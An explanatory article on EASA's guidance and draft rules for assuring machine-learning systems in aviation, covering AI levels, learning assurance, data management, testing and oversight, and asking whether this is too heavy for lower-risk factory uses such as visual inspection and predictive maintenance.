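# Aviation guidance on AI assurance and whether it is too heavy for lower-risk industrial systems

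## What certification, assurance and aviation guidance are

Aviation guidance on AI assurance consists of documents in which aviation authorities explain how a developer can show that a system containing machine learning works and is acceptably safe. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft and drafts the EU's aviation rules, has written some of the most detailed guidance. Its US counterpart, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), has its own roadmap. Factories and power plants also use machine learning, and engineers there have the same trouble showing that a trained model can be relied on, although a mistake would often cost only some money and hurt nobody.

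### Programmed software and trained models

Under DO-178C, the standard that developers of airborne software generally follow, the developer of critical software records links from each system requirement, through more detailed requirements, to the source code and tests. For example, a requirement might be that a horn sounds when the aircraft descends below a certain height with its landing gear still up. An engineer writes that requirement, a programmer implements it in a few lines of code, and a tester checks the code against it. A reviewer can follow the links to find the code that implements the requirement. The reviewer can also trace code back to requirements and find any line that serves none, which the developer then has to justify or remove.

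Now suppose the task is to find cracks in welds from photographs. Nobody can describe a crack in terms of pixels well enough to program it. So developers collect thousands of photographs, label each weld as cracked or sound, and feed them to a model, which is a large formula with adjustable numbers, often millions of them, called parameters. A training program repeatedly compares the model's output with the label and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. This is supervised learning. Unsupervised learning looks for structure in data without labels, and in reinforcement learning a program tries actions and receives rewards or penalties for the results.

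The code that runs the finished model is mostly multiplication and addition. A reviewer could trace every line of it to a requirement and still not know whether the system finds cracks, because that depends on the model's parameters. No single parameter represents a crack, so the requirement "find cracks longer than two millimetres" can't be matched to any one of them. EASA (2026), in a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, wrote that the behaviour of such systems "may be difficult to describe fully through flow-down of requirements". Flow-down is the practice of splitting a requirement into smaller ones until a programmer can code each of them.

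An engineer can still require that the inspection station as a whole miss no more than one cracked weld in ten thousand, and can test for it, but the chain of requirements below that level breaks. EASA's *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, the 2024 issue of the agency's Concept Paper, makes the same distinction. It keeps the requirements-based approach for the system as a whole and treats the layers that rely on learning as needing a different one. The existing methods still cover the ordinary software around the model, which might crop the photograph beforehand or sort the results afterwards.

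Scrutiny therefore shifts to the data and the training. If the labellers marked hairline cracks as sound, the model will too, and inspecting the code will not reveal the error. Developers also have to show that the model performs well on photographs it has not seen before (generalisation) and when conditions vary, such as when a lamp dims (robustness). EASA calls this work learning assurance. Its definition requires the developer to substantiate, with adequate confidence, that errors in a data-driven learning process have been identified and corrected, so that the result meets its requirements, generalises and is robust.

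### Assurance and certification

Assurance is planned work that produces evidence, at a stated level of confidence, that a system does what it should and is acceptably safe. Certification is a formal decision, by an authority or an accredited body, that a product or organisation meets set requirements. People often treat the two as the same, probably because they nearly always occur together in aviation, where the manufacturer does the assurance and the authority reviews the evidence before it certifies. In a factory, engineers may test a vision system for months without seeking a certificate. Unless a law specifically covers the system, the plant and its supplier decide between them how much evidence is enough.

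In aviation, how much assurance a function needs depends on what would happen if it failed. Engineers classify possible failures, called failure conditions, by their effect on the aircraft and the people in it. Each class has an accepted probability and an assurance level, which is a grade of rigour for the development work. The scheme for large aeroplanes is as follows.

| Failure condition | Typical effect | Accepted average probability per flight hour | Assurance level |
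|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ or less | A |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; serious or fatal injury to a few occupants | 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin or extra crew workload; possible injuries | 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin or slight extra workload | 10⁻³ or less, for reference only | D |
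| No safety effect | None | No figure | E |

The strictest figure comes from a rough calculation described in AMC 25.1309, EASA's guidance on safety assessment for large aeroplanes. Historically, there was about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system problems caused about a tenth of these, which gives a rate of 10⁻⁷ per flight hour for all system failures together. Regulators then assumed, arbitrarily by their own admission, that an aeroplane has about a hundred potentially catastrophic failure conditions. Dividing the rate equally among them gives 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for each. A billion hours is roughly 114,000 years of continuous flight, so engineers cannot demonstrate this figure by flying the aircraft. They have to calculate it from the failure rates of parts and the way the parts back each other up.

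The calculation suits things that wear out or break at random, such as pumps and relays. Software does neither. A programming error is there from the first day and causes trouble whenever the inputs that trigger it occur, so developers have no credible failure rate to put into the calculation. Software is therefore assigned a level from A to E, which sets how much care the authority requires in making it. DO-178C has 71 objectives at level A, 69 at B, 62 at C, 26 at D and none at E. At level A the tests must show that every condition in every decision in the code can change the outcome by itself, while at level D the developer need not measure how much of the code the tests exercise. Nobody has derived the 10⁻⁹ figure from these objectives. Aviation assumes that more rigour leaves fewer errors, and long experience in service gives it some reason to trust that assumption.

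A trained model fits this scheme awkwardly. Like other software, it gets a lettered assurance level, but it also has an error rate that anyone can measure on a test set, and that rate is often very high by aviation's standards. A model might misread one image in a thousand, while the target for catastrophic failures is about one in a billion flight hours. Errors per image and failures per flight hour are not directly comparable, but the gap is too wide for that to matter much. Where such a model supports a critical function, much of the safety has to come from outside the model, such as from independent checks or a pilot with time to notice an error.

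In its 2024 guidance, EASA said it would at first accept machine-learning components only if they contained nothing at level A or B, or at the equivalent levels in air traffic management. For unsupervised learning, it would accept only level D and its equivalents. It cited the shortage of operating experience and the lack of agreed methods for meeting some of the hardest objectives. In conventional design, two independent components that back each other up can sometimes each be assigned a lower level than the function they serve. For now, EASA does not allow this for items inside a machine-learning component.

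### Which documents bind

EU aviation law has two binding layers. The upper layer is Regulation (EU) 2018/1139, the Basic Regulation, which the European Parliament and the Council adopted. The lower layer consists of European Commission regulations on particular fields such as airworthiness or air traffic management. EASA drafts these and sends them to the Commission as an Opinion, and the Commission turns them into law.

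EASA can issue the layers underneath by its own Decision. Certification specifications and detailed specifications are technical standards. A certification specification binds an applicant once the authority includes it in the basis for approving that applicant's product. Acceptable means of compliance (AMC) describe one way to satisfy a rule, and a company that follows them can expect the authority to accept the result. A company may use another method if it can persuade the authority that the method also meets the rule. Guidance material (GM) explains what a rule means and creates no duty.

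A Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) comes before any of these. EASA uses NPAs to collect views on draft material before it issues its Opinions and Decisions, according to its *Notices of Proposed Amendment (NPAs)*. The Concept Paper comes earlier still and has no place in the hierarchy. EASA wrote it to show companies what the agency might one day expect.

EASA published its first AI roadmap in February 2020 as a starting point for discussion. Issue 1 of its Concept Paper, *First usable guidance for Level 1 machine learning applications*, followed in December 2021 and covered systems that assist a human. The AI levels describe how much authority a system has and are separate from the assurance levels A to E, which depend on how bad a failure would be. EASA published *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* in May 2023. Issue 2 of the Concept Paper, published on 6 March 2024, is 283 pages long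 and adds Level 2, in which the system can select and carry out actions itself under human oversight.

Formal rulemaking started on 19 June 2024. EASA's terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, divide the work into four parts: a general framework, its AMC and GM, adaptations for the aviation domains named in the EU AI Act, and adaptations for other domains such as aerodromes. EASA published the first draft, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It proposes detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness, with their AMC and GM. EASA wrote it in response to the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. Comments closed on 10 March 2026.

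On 3 June 2026 EASA published Proposed Issue 3 of the Concept Paper and invited comments until 12 August. The proposal adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (systems that reason with explicit rules and logic) and Level 3, or advanced automation, in which the human may be remote or absent (EASA, 2026). EASA had not published a final Issue 3 by 5 December 2026, when its download page still offered only the proposed version.

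The rules are no further along. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported on 10 September that NPA 2025-07 was still awaiting the agency's responses to comments. EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026) schedules the final decisions on it for 2027. A second NPA is to fit the general framework to individual aviation domains. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) said it was due in 2026, and the plan scheduled it for the first quarter. It was not on EASA's consultation list in late July, and Ryan still described it as forthcoming. The plan's dates for the next steps, an Opinion in 2026 and Commission regulations in 2027, now look optimistic.

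None of EASA's AI documents is legally binding today. The roadmaps are plans, NPA 2025-07 is a draft, and EASA states in Issue 2 that the paper does not yet amount to "definitive or detailed guidance" and that following it does not guarantee approval. Aircraft makers must still comply with ordinary aviation law, which applies to products with machine learning as it does to any others, and with any AI Act duties that have taken effect.

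EASA can still bring the Concept Paper into a particular project through a Certification Review Item, a document that records a point the applicant and the agency have to settle before approval. A company that wants its product certified then has to deal with the guidance, whatever its formal status. A bottling plant never applies to EASA for anything, so its engineers would follow the guidance only by choice or because a customer insisted. EASA has not pressed others to adopt its approach either. It told the Asian and Pacific authorities that it was not suggesting that anyone should copy one regulatory model unchanged.

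### The industrial systems at issue

Most of the argument about industry concerns three uses of machine learning. In visual quality inspection, a camera photographs each part on a production line and a model flags scratches, bad welds or missing components. A missed defect may let a faulty part reach a customer, while a false alarm leads someone to throw away or recheck a good part. In predictive maintenance, a model uses sensor readings such as vibration and temperature to estimate when a component such as a bearing will fail. An error means an unplanned stoppage or a component replaced too early. In process optimisation, a model recommends or sets operating values, such as kiln temperature, to save energy or raise output. A bad setting may spoil a batch, though plants commonly keep a separate, conventional safety controller that holds the process within fixed limits.

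Aviation has close equivalents of the first two. The use cases in EASA's 2024 guidance include detecting damage in X-ray, ultrasonic and thermographic images and planning corrosion inspections based on how an aircraft is used. The name of an application does not determine how dangerous it is, because much the same model might look for flaws in a turbine blade or a bathroom tile. Factory uses can also be dangerous, for example when the inspected part is a brake disc or the optimised process is a chemical reactor.

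A machine-learning system in a manufacturing, process or energy plant counts as a lower-risk industrial system if its failure would mainly lose money or reduce quality and the EU AI Act does not class it as high-risk. The Act's high-risk category does not correspond to assurance level A or B.

Some people hold that all AI should meet aviation's full standards, and others that EASA's guidance already adjusts to risk. Critics answer that even the adjusted version is too heavy for a system whose worst failure would spoil a batch of product. Who is right depends on whether lighter methods give enough assurance and on who decides that a system is lower-risk.

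## What the European guidance requires and whom it covers

The 2024 issue of EASA's Concept Paper applies to systems that contain at least one machine-learning model and have a safety-related or environmental use in a field under the Basic Regulation. The main fields are airworthiness, air operations, air traffic management, maintenance, training, aerodromes and environmental protection, but the paper does not cover everything in them. In airworthiness, it covers equipment that the rules require on an aircraft, or whose malfunction would reduce safety, even if the failure is classed as "minor". In maintenance, it covers systems that support tasks meant to catch unsafe conditions or tasks that could create one if done badly. It does not apply to a model that an airline uses to forecast how many seat covers it will need.

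Environmental uses are a partial exception to the focus on safety. EASA accepts that a model that estimates engine emissions may not be safety-critical, but says the guidance may still be relevant because people need confidence in the figures.

The paper mainly covers supervised learning and adds a first set of objectives for unsupervised learning. It leaves out reinforcement learning, Level 3 systems and online learning, in which a model keeps adjusting its parameters while it is in use. The developer has to freeze the model by the time the authority approves it.

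EASA also distinguishes the "AI/ML constituent" from the rest of a system. The constituent is the machine-learning model together with the ordinary software that prepares its input and processes its output. Some objectives apply to the whole system and others only to the constituent. Existing methods still cover the conventional parts, so a company that adds a camera model to a conventional landing system doesn't have to redo its work on the rest.

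### The AI levels

The company seeking approval, which EASA calls the applicant, determines a system's AI level by looking at how the system shares authority with its end user, such as a pilot, controller or mechanic. It considers who decides, who acts and who can override. In the table below, the examples for Levels 1B to 3A are EASA's own, and those for 1A and 3B illustrate its definitions.

| AI level | Who decides | Who acts | Who can override | Example |
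|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1A: human augmentation | The person | The person | The person, who has full authority | A tool predicts how fast an aircraft will climb, for a controller to take into account |
| 1B: human assistance | The person, with options from the system | The person | The person, who has full authority | A system suggests a radio frequency and the pilot accepts or changes it |
| 2A: cooperation | The person, or the system under the person's direction | The system | The person, who can check every decision and stop every action | An assistant configures the aircraft for an approach |
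| 2B: collaboration | Both; the system takes some decisions itself | Both | The person, who can intervene in every action | A virtual co-pilot shares the flying tasks with a single pilot |
| 3A: safeguarded automation | The system | The system | The person, after an alert and where safety or security requires it | An operator supervises a fleet of drones and ends one drone's flight |
| 3B: non-supervised automation | The system | The system | Nobody | A drone makes delivery flights with no one monitoring it |

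At Level 2A, the designers decide in advance which tasks the system does. At Level 2B, the person and the system can reassign tasks during the flight, so they have to communicate and maintain a shared understanding of the situation.

A system has one AI level, set by the most authority it can have, and it keeps that level even when running in a simpler mode. The applicant should classify the system by the broad tasks it performs with the user. Classifying its small internal functions instead could push the level too high, because a pilot was never supposed to supervise each of them. If in doubt, the applicant should assume the higher level.

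The rule for doubtful cases matters because EASA does not draw the line between Levels 1 and 2 quite consistently. EASA writes in its overview that the person carries out every action at Level 1. Its detailed criteria allow some automatic action at Level 1, provided that the system does not decide, but they also assign Level 2A to a system that automatically carries out a person's decision. A kiln controller that changes the temperature after an operator clicks "accept" could arguably fit either level, so the rule would place it at Level 2A.

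EASA notes that even a Level 1A system can be safety-critical, for example if a controller relies on a wrong prediction. Conversely, a machine that sorts bathroom tiles overnight with nobody watching would be Level 3B by these definitions, although its worst mistake would ruin a few tiles. A factory that used the scale would probably place a lot of fairly harmless equipment at the top, where the 2024 paper has no guidance.

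### Trustworthiness analysis

EASA sorts about 130 objectives into four building blocks: trustworthiness analysis, AI assurance, human factors and safety risk mitigation. Every applicant has to carry out the whole trustworthiness analysis. For the other blocks, the depth of the work depends on the AI level and the assurance level.

Suppose a company wants aircraft maintenance workshops to use a model that finds cracks in engine blades from ultrasonic images. It first lists the system's users, with their roles and expected training (CO-01). It then writes a concept of operations (CO-04), which describes how an inspector and the system divide the work and in what conditions. Its scenarios must include cases where the system performs badly. The company also uses this document to choose training data, so a common blade type missing from the document may be missing from the data too. Finally,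 the company states the system's AI level and gives its reasons (CL-01). A system that only highlights suspicious areas would be Level 1A, and one that recommends accepting or rejecting the blade would be Level 1B.

The next step is the safety assessment (SA-01). EASA wants the risk from a system with AI to be no higher than from an equivalent conventional one. The applicant lists the ways the constituent can fail, chooses performance measures related to those failures, and estimates how often each failure will happen. The applicant adds a margin to the error rate measured in development, because models usually do somewhat worse on new data, and then works out how the rest of the system affects the resulting rate.

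In an example with invented figures, the model misses 2 cracks in 1,000 during development, and the company adds a margin of 1 in 1,000, for a total of 3 in 1,000. A second, conventional inspection misses 1 crack in 100. If the two inspections fail independently, both will miss the same crack about 3 times in 100,000. But small cracks are hard for any inspection to find, so both may well miss the same ones, which would make the true figure higher. EASA tells applicants to check that supposedly independent parts have uncorrelated errors. It also suggests looking for conditions in which errors cluster, since an average can hide a type of blade that the model does very badly on.

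EASA acknowledges in a footnote that relating probability in machine learning to safety analysis is challenging and needs further investigation. It could build on existing assessment methods for aircraft systems and air traffic services. But maintenance, air operations, training and aerodromes had no guidance on initial safety assessment, so EASA planned to develop a separate AI risk assessment for them through rulemaking. The crack detector, which is about as close as aviation comes to factory inspection, falls in one of these fields, so EASA had not yet settled the method for assessing it.

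The applicant also plans for the time after approval by listing the data the system will record in service (SA-02) and setting target values and alarm thresholds (SA-03). For the crack detector, a sudden rise in the share of blades it flags might mean a workshop has changed its probes and the images no longer resemble the training data.

Three objectives cover information security. An attacker might alter an image slightly so that the model misses a crack (evasion), or tamper with the training data so that the model learns to ignore some cracks (poisoning). Attackers can also send a model many carefully chosen inputs and study its answers to prepare a worse attack. The applicant submits a list of such risks (IS-01), its protective measures (IS-02) and evidence that they work (IS-03). EASA acknowledges that no recognised protection works in all cases, and expects the defences of these systems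 to weaken faster than those of standard aviation technology. It wants the systems to fail safely if a new kind of attack gets through.

The last part is an ethics-based assessment (ET-01), which follows a checklist that an expert group of the European Commission published in 2020. EASA treats many of the questions, including all those on technical robustness, as answered by its other objectives. The company still has to analyse the system's environmental impact (ET-06), including whether it uses more energy than a system without AI and whether it could lead to more air traffic. It also has to assess whether inspectors will lose the skill of finding cracks unaided, and train them if so (ET-08). If the system has no effect on fairness between groups of people, the company only has to record that.

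Under ET-02, the applicant should ensure that the system bears "no risk" of creating over-reliance, emotional attachment or addictive behaviour, or of manipulating the user. This is oddly absolute, since no test could establish that there is no risk. The suggested means of compliance is more practical, at least for over-reliance, where the applicant tests whether users can still oversee the system.

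### AI assurance

Most of the AI assurance block concerns learning assurance. The applicant begins with a plan that describes each step and how it fits in with ordinary development (DA-01). It then submits the parameters of the operational design domain, the stated range of conditions in which the machine-learning component is meant to work (DA-03). For the crack detector, these might include the probe's frequency, the image contrast and the shape of the blade. If the range of one parameter depends on another, for example because a certain probe only works on thin blades, the description has to include that dependence.

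The domain for the model can be narrower than the one for the whole system. The workshop may receive blades that the model cannot handle, as long as the system detects them and responds safely, such as by passing them to an inspector. Under objective EXP-05, which applies at the stricter assurance levels, the system should monitor whether its inputs are within the limits for which the applicant has guaranteed performance. Here the applicant would submit the monitor's design and test results. EASA says that such monitoring can be fairly simple for a few sensor readings and much harder for images. A temperature can be checked against its range, but there is no obvious number for how unfamiliar a blade looks.

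The rest of the block deals with explainability, which EASA defines as the ability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information about how an AI application produces its results. EASA puts explanations for developers, authorities and accident investigators under AI assurance and those for end users under human factors, because a pilot on approach has little use for the details an engineer needs to find a fault. Under EXP-09, the applicant provides a way to record and retrieve enough data to explain the system's behaviour afterwards. For example, if a blade breaks six months after an inspection, an investigator should be able to find the image, the model's output and what the inspector did with it.

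### Human factors

The human factors block contains about a third of the objectives. Many of them apply only if the system uses spoken language or gestures, and others concern the close teamwork of Level 2B. Most of these would not apply to the crack detector.

EXP-12 would still matter, since under it the applicant should define explanations that let the user judge whether a decision or action is appropriate. If the screen shows only the word "reject", the inspector has little basis for deciding whether to follow it. An outline around the suspected crack gives the inspector something to check. Under EXP-15, the explanation also has to come at a useful time, given how urgent the situation is.

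Under HF-26, the applicant should minimise user errors caused by the design. EASA suggests simple screens, consistent terms and trials with as broad a range of users as possible, so the applicant would hand in its analysis of likely errors and the results of those trials. HF-27 covers errors in how people and AI divide the work. In a typical case, the user assumes the system will do a task that was the user's own. EASA models this part on crew resource management, which trains pilots to communicate and share tasks, and proposes a similar discipline for people working with AI.

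When the system fails, it should diagnose the failure and tell the user about it (HF-31), propose a solution (HF-32) and help carry it out (HF-33). These objectives make sense in a cockpit, where the crew cannot stop and call a technician. An inspector who is unsure about a blade can usually set it aside and wait. EASA partly allows for this by suggesting contingency plans such as manual processes "if applicable".

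### Safety risk mitigation

The fourth block exists because an applicant may not be able to examine the model's inner workings well enough to meet every objective. After planning the other work, the applicant decides whether the remaining risk calls for an extra layer of protection (SRM-01) and, if so, adds one (SRM-02). It submits its reasoning and the design of the protection. EASA mentions a monitor that watches the model's output, disables the AI when something goes wrong and hands over to a conventional backup. The user might also have a switch to turn off the AI function where it is safe to do so.

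Many plants keep a separate safety controller alongside an optimisation model, and it does much the same job. Under the aviation guidance, such a controller would only make up for gaps in explainability and learning assurance. EASA does not let it replace any of the trustworthiness analysis, so the plant would still have to describe the use, assess safety and security, and do the ethics-based assessment. The plant would also have to show that the controller was independent enough of the model, since a controller that reads the same faulty temperature sensor as the model may offer little protection.

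### What organisations have to do

Besides objectives for the system itself, the guidance has eight provisions for organisations that develop or use it and need an approval under the Basic Regulation. An aircraft designer, for example, normally holds a design organisation approval, which shows that the authority has examined its staff and procedures as well as its products. It would have to review its processes for AI (ORG-01) and ask EASA to accept the significant change to its design assurance system before it applied to certify the product. EASA says the change would affect almost all of the company's processes, including record-keeping and supplier supervision.

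Security work continues through design, production and operation (ORG-02), partly because two EU regulations on information security in aviation already require it. For its continuous safety assessment (ORG-03), the organisation collects data from service, looks for trends that reduce the safety margin, and fixes the problems it finds. For example, the maker of the crack detector could check whether later inspections found cracks in blades that the model had passed, but it would need the workshops to send back their results and might wait years for them.

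ORG-04 calls for continuing assessment of the ethical aspects. To comply, EASA suggests an AI ethics review board and a process for monitoring whether the system still follows the ethics guidance, though a company could presumably argue for an alternative to the board. Under ORG-05, suppliers, users and workers should have a way to report weaknesses, risks or bias.

Internal and external parties must be able to audit the system, "including especially the approving authorities" (ORG-06). The organisation adapts its training to AI (ORG-07), and EASA wants awareness training to reach staff at all levels, including top management. The licences and certificates of end users should take account of AI (ORG-08). This means changing an existing licence for a pilot or controller, but a person who monitors a vision system in a bottling plant usually doesn't have one.

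The guidance assumes throughout that an authority will review the applicant's work. The applicant justifies its AI level and argues that the remaining risk is acceptable, and the authority decides whether it agrees. In aviation, that authority is EASA or a national authority. EASA says it is already applying its first two concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, which are requirements for a particular product that the existing specifications do not fully address. The terms of reference for the rulemaking also cover this community, listing national authorities, holders of design and production approvals, and makers of unmanned aircraft among the affected parties.

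The authority also needs skills of its own. In its paper for the Asian and Pacific authorities, EASA advised them to ask what expertise, documents, audit access and test evidence they would need, and which evidence they could review themselves. It recommended early, non-binding technical talks to avoid late surprises on either side. A factory could copy all the documents and still have nobody in the authority's role. Its safety department, its customer or an outside assessor might take on that role, but they would have to agree on this first, and none of them would automatically have an aviation authority's power to refuse approval.

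### What the later drafts change

NPA 2025-07 keeps much of this structure. It covers AI Levels 1 and 2, supervised and unsupervised learning, AI assurance, human factors and ethics, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*. EASA plans to cover reinforcement learning, knowledge-based, hybrid and generative systems later. As in the Concept Paper, the requirements depend on how much authority the system has and how much it affects safety. EASA also initially limits how critical the system may be.

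The main change is the text's purpose. It responds to Chapter III, Section 2 of the AI Act, which sets requirements for high-risk systems, and EASA wants to support AI first in the aviation domains that Article 108 identifies.

The draft also has a risk assessment that applies across aviation. The regulatory affairs team at CAE, which makes flight simulators and trains pilots, told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that organisations would have to complete one before requesting authorisation for AI in any aviation context. It would cover traditional failures and hazards specific to AI. This could fill the gap in fields such as maintenance, although much will depend on the domain-specific rules still to come.

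The Concept Paper left online learning out of its scope, but EASA has since gone further, telling Halldale that continuous or online learning during operations "is not permitted in certified environments" at this stage. The approval tests would no longer apply to a model whose parameters had changed during operation. Developers can still retrain a model offline and introduce the new version through a controlled and documented change. In a factory, the same rule would prevent a predictive-maintenance model from retraining itself automatically as a machine ages, which can be useful. A plant that followed the aviation approach would collect the new data, retrain the model separately, test it and only then install it. Organisations would also define measurable performance indicators, watch for deviations and keep traceable records.

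*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post published the day after Proposed Issue 3 was released, describes the draft's opening chapters. The draft extends the guidance to large language models and to symbolic systems, which draw their own inferences from a store of knowledge, unlike ordinary programs, in which an engineer has written out every rule. It allows off-the-shelf language models only under strict limits on criticality and with careful evaluation. It excludes artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system that could do any kind of task, because no one can currently certify it.

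The scale also gains a Level 0, for AI that gathers and analyses information without direct contact with an end user and, in EASA's words, "without link to decision-making". A program that sorts vibration data in the background might qualify, but not if its output is used to decide when to replace a bearing.

Level 3 poses a harder problem because the AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems, but no person takes part in the operation at Level 3B. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* describes two solutions in the proposal. Under remote oversight, a person steps in when the system raises an alert. Under delegated oversight, a separate, independent system monitors it as a human supervisor would. Remote oversight works only if the alert comes in time, and delegated oversight requires the applicant to prove a second system, which must recognise danger at least as well as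 the person it replaces.

This changes the purpose of the fourth building block. The 2024 paper uses it to compensate for what the applicant cannot explain or fully assure, whereas the proposal uses it to manage the dangers of automation with little or no direct human oversight. Under the proposal, an EASA board could also lower an AI system's required assurance level by one step if the system demonstrably makes operations safer overall (a "net safety benefit"), though never for the most catastrophic failures. Applicants could gather some of their evidence in "shadow operations", which collect real-world data before anyone relies on the system.

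## How developers are asked to show that a trained model can be relied on

EASA arranges the steps of learning assurance in a W, whereas engineers traditionally draw development as a V. On the left side of the V, engineers break requirements down from the aircraft to the code, and on the right side they test the code, the systems and the aircraft against those requirements. The W has a second dip because developers effectively build a machine-learning model twice. They first train it, usually on powerful computers, and test the result. Then they convert it into a version that runs on the equipment it will be used on, and test that version too.

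EASA developed the process with Daedalean, a company that makes AI for aircraft, in two projects called Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN). A neural network is a model built from layers of simple connected units, and most image recognition uses one. The first report appeared in 2020. The second project dealt mainly with the second dip of the W. It ended in May 2021 after ten months, and by then the partners had investigated every step of the W, according to AVweb's *Daedalean and EASA Conclude Second Project*. Aviation Week's *Daedalean Advances First AI Applications With EASA Project* quotes the team's requirement that "performance guarantees are not lost" between development and operation. Both studies contributed to the proposed guidance for Level 1 systems, according to AIN's *Joint machine learning and neural network study support EASA guidance* (2021).

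One reason for a new process is that the usual measure of thorough testing is nearly useless for a neural network. Developers of critical software measure how much of the code their tests exercise. But Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all the units of a network to some degree, so a single test can reach 100% coverage.

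### Requirements

The developer of the crack detector for engine blades would start by listing what the model has to achieve (DA-02). The list might include the largest acceptable share of missed cracks, the time allowed per image and the data the system has to record. It also covers how the system will detect images unlike those in its training data. Mistakes at this stage are serious because a team can train an excellent model for the wrong task, such as finding surface cracks when the dangerous ones are inside the blade.

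When defining the operational design domain, the developer pays particular attention to rare conditions. EASA calls a condition an edge case if it is rare on one parameter and a corner case if it is rare on at least two. A very thin blade might be an edge case, and a very thin blade in an image with very low contrast might be a corner case.

Some bad data looks normal. EASA uses "inlier" for an error that falls within the permitted range, such as a temperature of 68 recorded in Fahrenheit but read as Celsius. A "novelty" lies within every stated range but belongs outside because the developer left out a parameter. For example, the developer might not have listed coatings, and a new coating might change how a blade reflects ultrasound. Experts therefore review the parameters and their ranges (DA-07), though they may overlook the same things as the developer.

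The developer also writes requirements for the data, including its origin, accuracy, resolution and labelling (DA-04). Later steps often produce further requirements, such as a minimum image contrast. The developer must pass these to the people doing the safety assessment (DA-08), who might otherwise assume the model can handle any image.

### Data management

The developer then collects images that match the operational design domain (DM-01), and people or software label them (DM-02). Cleaning the data can introduce new errors. If someone deletes strange-looking images because they assume the probe was faulty, they may also delete images of some of the rarest cracks. EASA therefore wants the developer to be able to trace every data set back to its source and reproduce each operation performed on it.

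At this stage, the most important properties of the data are completeness and representativeness. A data set is complete if it sufficiently covers the whole operational design domain, so one with no thin blades is incomplete. It is representative if its key characteristics are distributed much as they will be in use. A data set in which half the blades are cracked may be complete, but it is unrepresentative if only one blade in 200 is cracked in service.

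A developer can check completeness by dividing each parameter into ranges and counting the images in every combination of ranges. This works well for a few parameters, but ten parameters with four ranges each give 4¹⁰ combinations, or about a million, and most will be empty. With images, it is also impossible to list everything that might vary, such as all possible backgrounds. To check representativeness, the developer can use standard statistical tests to compare the distribution of something simple, like brightness, with the expected one. EASA says that such tests may be too shallow for images.

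The developer divides the data into three sets (DM-06). The training set is used to adjust the model's parameters. The validation set is used to compare versions of the model and choose settings, such as the number of layers. The test set is used to measure the finished model's performance, so it should contain nothing that influenced the model's design. Keeping the test set separate guards against a model that has memorised its examples. Two scans of the same blade are nearly identical, so avoiding duplicate images isn't enough. If one scan is in the training set and the other is in the test set, the model can get the answer right by recognising the blade.

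For low-criticality applications, EASA suggests that some overlap between the sets could be acceptable. This seems an odd place to save effort, because keeping test images separate usually takes little work and a contaminated test set can make a poor model look good.

### Training and testing the model

Before training begins, the developer records the type of model (LM-01) and the requirements for training it (LM-02). The requirements include the expected performance on each data set and acceptable levels of robustness. Setting these beforehand stops a team from choosing them to fit its results.

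During training, the developer keeps the curves that show how the error changes (LM-05). If the error on the training set keeps falling while the error on the validation set rises, the model is overfitting, which means it is learning accidental details of its examples. A model can also be too simple to capture the pattern. The developer has to balance these two problems when choosing the type of model, and show that the training process is reproducible (LM-07).

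The finished model then goes through several kinds of test. The developer measures its performance on the test set (LM-09) and passes the result to the safety assessment. This mainly tests generalisation, which EASA defines as performance on unseen data from the same distribution as the training data. A crack detector can therefore generalise well in this sense and still fail when a workshop switches to a different probe.

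Robustness is broader, covering all foreseeable conditions, though EASA's objective for it (LM-13) concerns adverse ones. The developer tests the model on edge and corner cases, inputs from outside the training distribution, and images altered to fool it, as in an evasion attack. Optimisation software can search for such alterations.

EASA treats stability separately. A trained model is stable if small changes to the input cause only small changes to the output (LM-12). If two inputs x and x′ differ by less than δ, then the outputs f(x) and f(x′) differ by less than ε. The learning algorithm should be stable too (LM-11). To check this, the developer can retrain the model with a few examples replaced or with different random starting values. If the new model behaves very differently, the original model's good result may have been partly luck.

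When developers find a weakness in testing, they naturally add similar examples to the training data and retrain the model. EASA warns that this may invalidate the test set, because they have now used its results to improve the model. They may then need to collect a new test set. For the crack detector, that could mean waiting for more cracked blades, so a team that tests carelessly early on can run out of valid test data.

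### Converting the model and testing it again

The second dip of the W begins when the developer freezes the model and converts it for the workshop equipment. The developer removes the parts used only for training, changes the file format and may use simpler arithmetic to save time. Each change can slightly alter the results. Suppose the system reports a crack whenever the model's score exceeds 0.5. An image that scored 0.5004 during development might score 0.4998 after rounding, and the system would miss the crack.

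So the developer sets tolerances for such differences (IMP-01) and checks the effect of each transformation (IMP-04). Writing the software that runs the model is fairly ordinary work, and EASA expects the existing rules for airborne software to cover most of it. Hardware is harder because graphics processors, which many AI systems use, have features that the existing guidance does not account for, including complex interference between tasks and variable timing.

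The developer runs the converted model on the test set (IMP-08) and repeats the stability and robustness checks (IMP-09 and IMP-10). Even if the software has no errors, different mathematical libraries on the two computers can produce different results (IMP-07). The developer then tests the model with its surrounding software on the final equipment, and again with the actual sensors connected (IMP-11). These tests can reveal problems that do not appear with stored images, such as a probe that delivers its data in the wrong order.

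Before finishing, the developer checks that the verification was thorough. This includes confirming that the test data cover the whole operational design domain (DM-08) and that the performance tests cover every pair of its parameters (LM-16). Testing pairs is much more manageable than testing full combinations, because ten parameters with four ranges each give 720 pairs of ranges from different parameters, compared with about a million combinations of all ten. However, pairwise tests may miss a failure that needs three unusual conditions at once. Finally, the developer returns to the top of the W and verifies the original requirements with conventional methods (DA-10). Throughout, the developer keeps the data sets and tools under version control (CM-01), so that an investigator can later find out which data produced which model.

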